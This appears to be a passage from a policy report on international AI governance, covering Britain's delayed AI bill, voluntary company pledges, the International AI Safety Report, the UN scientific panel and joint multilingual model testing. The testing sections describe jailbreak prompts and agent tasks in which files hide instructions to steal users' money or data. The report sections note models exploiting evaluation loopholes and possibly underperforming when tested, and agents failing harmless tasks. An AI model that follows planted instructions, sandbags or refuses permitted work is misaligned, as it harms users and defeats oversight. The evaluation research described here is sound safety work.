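Of the companies named above, only Zhipu had signed in Seoul. If the Chinese text was inspired by the Seoul one, the summit influenced companies that never signed its commitments. But the 2023 White House pledges covered many of the same topics, so the similarity alone does not prove that Seoul was the source. China has not yet turned its companies' commitments into law either, and its registration rules still mostly concern content.

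### Why does Britain have no frontier AI law?

Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley, and co-chaired the second, so it is a good place to look for evidence that pledges delay legislation. A week before Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make companies' voluntary agreements legally binding.

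Britain therefore planned to move from pledges to law. A bill would have required companies to give their models to the AI Security Institute for testing, as Computing reported in *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. But ministers kept postponing it because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration. In November 2025 a minister could not tell the House of Lords when such a bill might appear, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

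The government's reasons have changed since then. In July 2026, a minister told the Lords that the best approach was "context-specific regulation", in which rules depend on how each sector uses AI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At the Labour Party conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

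The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the online publication Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law, as Breese reported. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training. British copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. The photo agency Getty Images dropped the training claim in its lawsuit against Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

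Two British parliamentary committees asked for legislation in autumn 2026. One of them was the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for a single AI regulator, stricter duties for riskier systems and prior approval for some of them. It pointed out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. The committee also wanted Britain to keep a leading role at international summits, so it did not see summits and legislation as alternatives.

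The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt deployment. It praised the AI Security Institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or that anyone will act when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

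On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI law. He plans to seek them through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) noted that the government had set no timetable for a bill. A week later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that no single country could pass an AI law, and that a British one could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

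#### Did pledges cause the delay?

Some evidence suggests that voluntary cooperation made it easier for British ministers to delay regulation. When peers asked about regulation in July 2026, the minister repeatedly cited the AI Security Institute, which depends on companies' goodwill. In June, a speaker in the Lords had attacked the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Hansard, 2026). If companies had refused to cooperate, ministers would have found it harder to defend having no law.

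But the best-documented reason for dropping the original bill was fear of the American government's reaction. Reynolds's worry about access would exist even without the summits. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. A developer might release a model later in Britain to avoid an extra set of rules. That risk would be smaller if Britain copied duties that the EU or California already enforces, since large developers would have little more to do.

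Putting international principles first could cause a longer delay. Burnham is aiming for an agreement in November 2027, and any government whose consent he needs could hold it up. The plan is also somewhat inconsistent with Britain's own record. By 22 September 2026, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and compulsory measures before release, according to Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

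Even so, the government has not ruled out legislation. In September, a spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will gain much of the testing power it planned in 2024, without a separate AI law. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill would not deal with all the problems AI raises.

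Some companies may want the government to go further. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told MPs that people at leading developers, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed. Avoiding regulation therefore does not seem to be every company's reason for offering pledges, although critics of pledges often assume it is.

### Voluntary access in the United States

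The US federal government moved from pledges to binding rules within months. The first companies made their White House pledges in July 2023. In October, President Biden's executive order used an existing defence law to require developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. In 2024 Belfield suggested that such duties might grow into risk assessments and government approval before training. But President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. No such duty is in force now, partly because an executive order is much easier to cancel than an act of Congress.

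The Trump administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China catch up. Its system of voluntary access is consistent with that view, so it would probably oppose strict licensing whether or not companies had made pledges in Seoul. Members of Congress have still drafted laws despite the voluntary system. The House draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft's override of state laws is a major obstacle to agreement, and it has little to do with the summits.

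OpenAI more clearly tried to use voluntary arrangements in place of law. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, the company wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt this idea, which could have exempted OpenAI from the state's rules because it already had an agreement with the federal AI safety institute.

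### How the Basel banking standards became law

In banking, non-binding international standards have become national law. Central banks from ten large economies set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. The committee's decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed on the first Basel accord, under which international banks should hold capital (money that can absorb losses) worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

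For example, a bank with $100 million of ordinary business loans needed $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so $100 million of mortgages required $4 million. American regulators and the European Community wrote the standard into their own rules within about a year, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it.

Several conditions made this possible, and AI lacks most of them. The people who negotiated the accord supervised banks and could change the rules at home. In 1983 Congress had told American regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to do the same. Most governments at the AI summits have no regulator with similar powers over frontier developers. The EU has one, but Britain would need a new law to enforce a risk threshold that its minister agreed to at a summit.

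The Basel negotiators could also rely on a capital ratio calculated from a bank's accounts. Regulators argued about the risk weights, but they could tell whether a bank had reached the 8% minimum. No comparable measure exists for the risk of a frontier model. Computing power is easy to count but is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and companies define dangerous capabilities differently.

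Access to markets was another source of pressure. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard in 1987, and other countries had reason to fear that the two would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the rest of the group then joined a common agreement. The equivalent for AI would be a joint US-EU standard for every developer selling in their markets. The EU has set a standard, but the US federal government has not.

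Since 2012 the Basel Committee has also checked whether its members' rules match the agreed standards, and it publishes the grades. In 2014 it judged the EU "materially non-compliant". Governments could similarly compare national AI rules with what they agreed at a summit, even without a single measure of risk. No summit has set up such a review.

The Basel Committee took fourteen years from its founding to reach its first accord, and members have implemented some later standards years late. California made safety frameworks a legal requirement only sixteen months after the Seoul summit. It could act quickly because most of the leading American developers were in the state and its legislature did not need foreign agreement.

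### What do pledges add once there is a law?

Pledges matter most for companies that the law does not cover. The Commission's first list of Code of Practice signatories, from August 2025, had more than two dozen companies, including eight of the twenty Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which had objected to the Code's copyright rules, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

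The other ten were 01.AI, G42, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, NVIDIA, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some may not offer a model in Europe powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. For a Chinese or Emirati developer that serves only its home market, the Seoul pledge may be its only public promise about severe risks. But none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework.

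Pledges can also contain promises that laws leave out. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to deploy a model that exceeds their own risk thresholds. California and New York prohibit this only if the company's own framework does. The EU's Code contains a similar promise, but signing is voluntary, and Meta has not signed. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but its most explicit promise to stop on its own is in the Seoul commitments. That promise has become less reassuring now that Meta and other leading developers have weakened their policies on pausing.

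Companies also still have a lot of freedom in how they use outside evaluators. California requires large developers to describe how they use them but not to give them any particular access. In November 2026, Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). At the same hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. A future pledge could limit such redactions to security and trade secrets, and companies could adopt it before any legislature acts.

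Pledges might also serve as a fallback if a law is overridden. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their safety rules, the promises American developers made in Seoul would remain. But the developers could rewrite their frameworks without risking a state fine, as several did before California's law took effect.

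## What do shared scientific reports and joint model testing add?

Two technical projects that began at the summits continue between meetings. The International AI Safety Report regularly reviews research on advanced AI, and a network of government institutes tests models together. The report gave governments a common account of the risks about a year and a half before the United Nations produced one, and the network has learned a good deal about why laboratories get different results when they test the same model. But few laws clearly draw on the report, and no regulator is known to accept another country's tests of frontier models in place of its own.

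### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

Governments asked for the report at Bletchley in 2023. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the writers then send a full draft to three groups: advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, a panel of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior researchers disagree about a lot. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many such predictions. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta,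 Microsoft and OpenAI.

Yoshua Bengio's team decides the final text of the International AI Safety Report. Governments' advisers give technical feedback but cannot veto a sentence, and the report recommends no policies. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. Without that step, Bengio's team can publish faster and include findings that a government dislikes, but no government has formally agreed to the report's contents.

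The United States probably did not nominate an adviser for the 2026 edition. The report refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations" and names 32, including China, India, the EU and the UN, but not the United States. The list doesn't explain why. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write the report.

### What did the 2026 edition conclude?

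Bengio and colleagues sort AI's risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. They found more evidence than a year earlier that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

The most important finding for regulators was that models had become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

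An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of that year, the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the length of software task agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase each year. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, partly to deal with this problem.

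### Do regulators use the report?

In July 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a private discussion among AI policy specialists. Tanner and colleagues record that participants saw the report's three risk categories in Chinese AI law and linked the report to the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53. The legal texts only partly support these connections.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident, which overlap with the international report's subjects but don't follow its categories. The law's opening findings credit a Californian expert group on frontier AI, whose report drew on the international one. Any influence the international report had on the law was therefore probably indirect.

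China's binding rules on generative AI contain nothing like the three categories. The closest match is the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is only guidance. It separates risks within the technology, risks from how people apply it, and knock-on effects on society, which correspond roughly to malfunctions, misuse and wider social effects. But the first two headings were already in the 2024 version, which came out after the interim international report and before the first full one. Anyone sorting AI risks might also arrive at something similar.

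But the New Delhi summit suggests that a minister can welcome the science without putting it into a diplomatic text. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the report's 2026 edition praising its attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. His government hosted the summit the same month, and the declaration agreed there does not contain the word "risk".

So far, the report may have helped mainly by saving governments work. A country without its own specialists can get a reviewed summary of the evidence for free, and officials from different countries can start discussions from the same facts. This is useful but hard to measure, and little of it would be visible in the law.

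### What does the UN's scientific panel add?

The United Nations now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. They come from all five UN regions and serve three-year terms. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. It presented its preliminary report to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July.

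Like the summit report, it makes no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The two reports also share some topics, including biological risks, jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions. Both identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release.

The UN panel covers more subjects, including human rights, culture, child safety and the environment. Its preliminary report documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It also estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Bengio's other team narrowed its own work in response to the UN's plans. The 2025 summit report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition left these out and concentrated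 on risks from the most capable models.

This division of labour makes a second report easier to justify. The UN panel can also reach governments that have never attended a summit or had a say in who advises Bengio's writers. The drawbacks are mainly the time and attention required, since both bodies need experts from a fairly small field and officials now have two long reports to read. A third series, from the World Internet Conference in Beijing, began in November 2026. It gives priority to crime, false information and failures of critical systems, and treats catastrophic risks as serious but poorly understood.

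Bengio leads both the summit report and the UN panel, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with different leaders would be. If one team misjudged a risk, the other might well repeat the mistake.

Within about a week of the release of the UN panel's preliminary report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the panel's independence. Governments voted on the panel's membership, which gives it a broader mandate than the summit report but also exposes it more to politics. The summit report relies heavily on a few supporters, because Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, would help outsiders judge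 how independent the panel and the summit report are.

### The testing network and its three exercises

The testing network grew out of the statement leaders signed in Seoul, and it began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor India has ever been a member.

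The network started as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names.

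Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found three published joint exercises.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages |
| Second, early 2025 (language strand) | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated parts | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in 10 languages |
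| Third, July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking; France and South Korea ran variations | Unnamed models working as agents | Fraud and data leaks in 9 languages; hacking puzzles |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used the pilot to learn how to run an evaluation jointly, so it chose tests that were probably already too easy for leading models. Technical staff from the three countries met weekly and wrote down each choice they made about prompts and settings.

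#### Do safeguards work in other languages?

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Native speakers then judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable answers 85% and 74% of the time on average. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and had the most trouble with the attempts to trick them. In Japan's own tests, these attempts worked on one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English.

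The exercise also tested whether another AI model could replace the human judges, which would make large evaluations much cheaper. The results were poor in some languages. Japan's institute compared the two on 800 answers. The human judges found 111 unacceptable, and the AI judge flagged only 52 of those. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. It raised no false alarms, so a laboratory could use it as a first filter but not to declare a model safe.

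#### How safely do agents behave?

The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools such as email and web search to carry out a task. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to send away the user's money or data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one of the two agents passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%.

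An agent could fail without causing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to work the tools, so these figures don't show how often agents caused harm. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language once, on 156 tasks, and warn against reading much into small differences. The automated judges did worse than before. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

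Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which helped make this exercise less dependent on English-language ideas of risk. But Singapore ran those tasks and designed the scoring. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth does not fully explain which countries run models. A country that only translates and marks answers learns something about testing, but it may be unable to repeat the test when the next model comes out.

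### Why do two laboratories get different results from the same model?

If laboratories in two countries test how often a model can break into a computer system, they could reach different answers at almost every stage.

Two laboratories testing the same model may not be testing quite the same thing. The companies that host a model can run it in compressed form or limit how much text it can take in, and either change may weaken it. One laboratory may also test the public version with its safeguards on, which shows what an ordinary user could do, while the other has special access to a version without safeguards, which shows what the model is capable of.

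A laboratory can also change a model's instructions and settings. It can let the model reason for longer, give it more tools, or raise its "temperature", which makes its output more random. In the hacking part of the third exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia measured some of these effects by running two models on 119 puzzles and changing one setting at a time. Most of the changes made little difference, which surprised the testers. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped. A higher temperature made one model worse but not the other. The choice of puzzles mattered most, as both models did far better on one set than on the other.

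The number of attempts also affects the results. On the easier set, each model solved about half of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, a laboratory that gives it one attempt per puzzle will report a success rate of about 20%. If the other laboratory allows ten attempts and counts a single success as enough, it will report about 89% (1 − 0.8^10, assuming that the attempts are independent). Both figures are correct, but the 20% describes how reliable the model is, while the 89% describes what a patient attacker could achieve with it.

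The results of joint tests also depend on who marks them. In the Japanese comparison, people rejected about 20% of one model's answers and the automated judge rejected about 10%, although both saw the same 400 answers. Human reviewers can also disagree with each other. Vij and colleagues describe a case in which a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection. The French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English reviewer did not. Canada's reviewers, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, found that some of the prompts no longer described anything malicious.

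Two laboratories that test the same model with identical methods can still get different results by chance. If the model passes 46% of all possible tasks of some kind and each laboratory picks 156 of them at random, the standard error of each result is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 4 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two results is √2 times larger, about 5.6 points. A gap of up to about 11 points, or two standard errors, could therefore plausibly be due to chance.

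The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on these problems, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It recommends that laboratories always use the same scoring when they compare models. Prompts are harder to standardize, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. To find the limits of a model's abilities, laboratories may need to adapt the prompt to each model and record every change. They should also make those changes using one set of questions and report results from another, because otherwise the results may reflect how well they tuned the prompt to those questions.

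### What would mutual recognition require?

The hacking example shows why comparable methods have to come before mutual recognition. Suppose two regulators demand extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of the puzzles, but one tests with a single attempt and the other with ten. If they accept each other's results without agreeing on the number of attempts, the stricter country in effect adopts the weaker test, because a developer can take its model to the single-attempt laboratory, score 20% and avoid the safeguards in both places.

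Besides agreeing on a method, laboratories need to test the same model separately and show that their results match within a known margin. Australia and Japan made a start in the second exercise by repeating some of Singapore's tests. Each regulator then has to trust that the other's laboratory is competent and free from pressure by the developer, and it needs to see enough of the records to check. Its own law must also allow it to rely on foreign evidence.

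The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards recognising each other's inspections of drug factories. They first had to assess one another's inspectors, and the arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. A similar arrangement for AI could spare developers repeated tests without making any government give up its power to block a model.

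AI testing is at a much earlier stage. The network's guidance covers automated tests of a model's abilities but leaves out agents, safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Regulators worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons need the tests it leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that members support, such as setting clear objectives and making results reproducible, and five unresolved questions, including how much evaluators should reveal. A laboratory must describe its method so that others can repeat it, but a full description of a test involving biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

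Governments also haven't agreed on how much risk is too much. In 2024 Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* argued that the network would need common risk thresholds as well as common tests. The network has begun work on the tests, but the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul have not appeared. Without them, governments could get the same test results and still disagree about whether a 20% success rate is acceptable.

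Current law limits what recognition of foreign test results could achieve. California does not require any particular test, so a foreign result would have nothing to replace. Recognition is more promising in the EU, because the Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real conditions, and the AI Office belongs to the network. The Office could start, without a treaty, by accepting evidence from another member's laboratory as part of a developer's Model Report. China is furthest from recognition, because its compulsory tests mainly concern content and it takes no part in the network's work on methods.

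Laboratories could also agree on a result that is wrong. If a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability, every laboratory may report the same misleadingly low score.

### Could this work continue without leaders' summits?

Most of the joint testing already happens outside the summits. The network met in San Diego in 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026, both times alongside academic machine learning conferences. It ran its third exercise five months after the Paris summit and published its guidance five months after the New Delhi summit. Members can write further guidance without a declaration from national leaders, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says they will turn to this next, especially for agents.

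Some of this work would probably have happened without any summits. Britain and the United States agreed to cooperate on testing before the Seoul meeting. The network's guidance builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which opened it for public comment in early 2026 as part of its own work. Companies and universities also had reasons to improve their tests.

The summits made the biggest difference at the start. Bletchley and Seoul gave several governments a reason to set up institutes within a few months of each other, and the Seoul statement brought them into one group. With only bilateral cooperation, Kenya might not have taken part, and there would probably not have been tests in ten languages, because no two members had the necessary speakers.

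Political support still affects the technical work. The United States took no part in the third exercise, although it remained a member and the British-led team used American software for some of the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. The network may have chosen to write guidance first, but a group that stops testing models together will find it harder to show that its laboratories agree. The network needs staff, computing power and access to new models every year, and a summit helps only if governments use it to provide them.

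## Do the summits duplicate the work of other international bodies?

The AI summits overlap heavily with other international bodies on skills, development and access to AI, and much less on the dangers of frontier models. The overlap has grown since 2023, as other bodies have taken up AI and the summits have moved from severe risks towards subjects the United Nations already covered.

### How the forums compare

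Six other forums address some of the same issues as the summits. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure.

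| Forum | Members | Role of companies | Subject | Output | Follow-up | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summit series** | Whoever the host invites; 92 endorsers in New Delhi | Attend and make pledges | Severe risks at first, now also access and investment | Declarations, pledges, scientific report | Up to each host | No secretariat; hosts known until 2028 |
| **G7 Hiroshima process** | G7 and EU, with 57 countries in a "Friends Group" | Report on their own practices | Advanced AI | Principles, code of conduct, company reports | Yearly reports to the OECD | OECD staff run the reporting |
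| **UN Global Dialogue** | All 193 UN members | Attend alongside governments | Opportunities, the AI divide, safety, human rights | Debate, informed by a scientific panel | Second session in May 2027 | No mandate beyond that session |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Countries that ratify it, in Europe or elsewhere | Observed the negotiations | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Binding treaty | Meetings of the parties | Permanent |
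| **G20** | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Advise through a business group | The world economy; AI is one item | Leaders' declarations, AI principles (2019) | Depends on the yearly presidency | No secretariat |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 29 signatories | Exhibit at the Shanghai conference where countries signed | Development, open technology, security | Founding agreement | Still to come | Planned headquarters in Shanghai |
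| **Pax Silica** | 24 signatories | Cooperate on supply chains | Chips, minerals, AI infrastructure | Non-binding declaration, some funding | Summits and pilot projects | Run by the US State Department |

Only the Council of Europe's treaty sets binding rules on how governments handle AI. It lets each country decide how to apply those rules to private companies, and it exempts national security, so it adds little on frontier models.

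The United States and China both take part in the summit series, the UN and the G20. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues (January 2025), argued that the summits were the only AI forum besides the UN where China considered itself a founding member. It said that China does not accept the G7 and the OECD as legitimate places for global governance, and that the UN is badly suited to negotiating detailed technical agreements between major powers. China has since launched its own organisation, but without the United States. The summit series is therefore still the only one of the seven forums that is devoted to AI, includes both powers and has persuaded developers from both countries to sign the same safety promises.

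### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima process is the nearest equivalent to the Seoul commitments. G7 leaders launched it in May 2023, six months before Bletchley, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct listing 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly. The G7 would have had a code for developers even without the summits.

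The OECD runs the reporting for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Organisations answer questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first version of the questionnaire, launched in February 2025 at the time of the Paris summit, had 39 questions. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American.

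They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mostly about models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how, and the answers rarely included figures such as error rates. For example, a reader could learn that a company attacks its own models to find weaknesses, but not how many it finds.

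The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list if it goes more than a year without submitting a report or acts in a way that contradicts one. This penalty is mild, but the Seoul commitments include no penalty.

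Participation has been modest. The OECD published the first 19 reports in May 2025, and a year later the total was 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework submitted a report.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version of its framework for monitoring the G7 Hiroshima AI Code, with separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it (OECD, 2026), including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic had committed to the first round, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, but is not among the organisations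 named for the second.

Companies are expected to explain how they find and reduce risks under both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments, but only the Seoul commitments also call for thresholds and a promise to stop. The OECD accepts Hiroshima reports only from organisations based in its member countries, in members of a related AI partnership, or in countries that have adopted its AI principles. China is in none of these groups, so Zhipu could sign in Seoul but cannot report to the OECD. Mistral never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it has promised the OECD a report, which may provide at least some of the missing information.

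### The AI meetings of summer 2026

Between 15 June and 20 July 2026, governments held at least six large international meetings on AI or digital policy. Tanner and colleagues describe them in a briefing for a group of policy specialists.

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June and had a working lunch with technology executives, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Pax Silica met in Washington on 25 and 26 June. The UN's Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with participants from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, held its AI for Good summit there from 7 to 10 July. The summit drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). A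 UN forum on the information society also ran in Geneva all that week. China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference followed in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July.

#### Subjects that came up more than once

Help for poorer countries came up most often. It was one of four themes at the Global Dialogue and the main purpose of a new ITU commission. The commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people still offline. In Shanghai, Chinese officials presented the World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to help countries build their own AI. The New Delhi summit had covered the same subject five months earlier.

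Child safety was also raised twice. G7 leaders called for AI systems suited to the user's age, and three weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Company leaders had several chances to meet heads of government, too. The ITU's commission has about 44 members, including the presidents or prime ministers of several countries and senior people from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

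Work on testing is also spreading across several bodies. The ITU held a workshop on benchmarks on 8 July, and a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative at the AI for Good summit to pool evaluation methods and resources. The testing network met the same month, but it does not include China, so the institute had a good reason to go elsewhere. Even so, laboratories may end up with two sets of methods for the same tests.

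#### What only one meeting did

Some of the summer's work had no equivalent elsewhere. The UN's scientific panel presented its first findings to a meeting open to every country. Under Pax Silica, the State Department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million for a system that verifies the origin of chips and minerals and speeds up their shipment, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a new organisation.

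The results that Tanner and colleagues list include no risk thresholds and no new promises by frontier developers to hold back a dangerous model. The closest was a discussion among G7 leaders about sharing information on incidents. The other meetings had therefore not taken over the summits' original subject.

#### The G7 leaders left out their own process

G7 leaders adopted nine declarations in Évian, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process. The OECD had relaunched the process's reporting framework less than three weeks earlier, at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting.

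The omission did not stop the reporting, because the OECD has staff to run it and had already set a 1 September deadline for reports to its next review. But companies may see less reason to report without leaders' attention, which is one of the main things a G7 process can offer them. By contrast, national leaders attend the summits, but no permanent staff collect what companies promised.

### Is one organisation better than many?

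In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed a single international organisation for AI against many separate ones. They argued that a central body would have more political power and would save governments from following many forums, but could be slow to act and hard to reform. They concluded that a well-designed organisation could help, but a poorly designed one might be worse than having many. They expected governance to stay fragmented for a while and thought it important to watch whether the separate bodies would organise themselves or prove inadequate.

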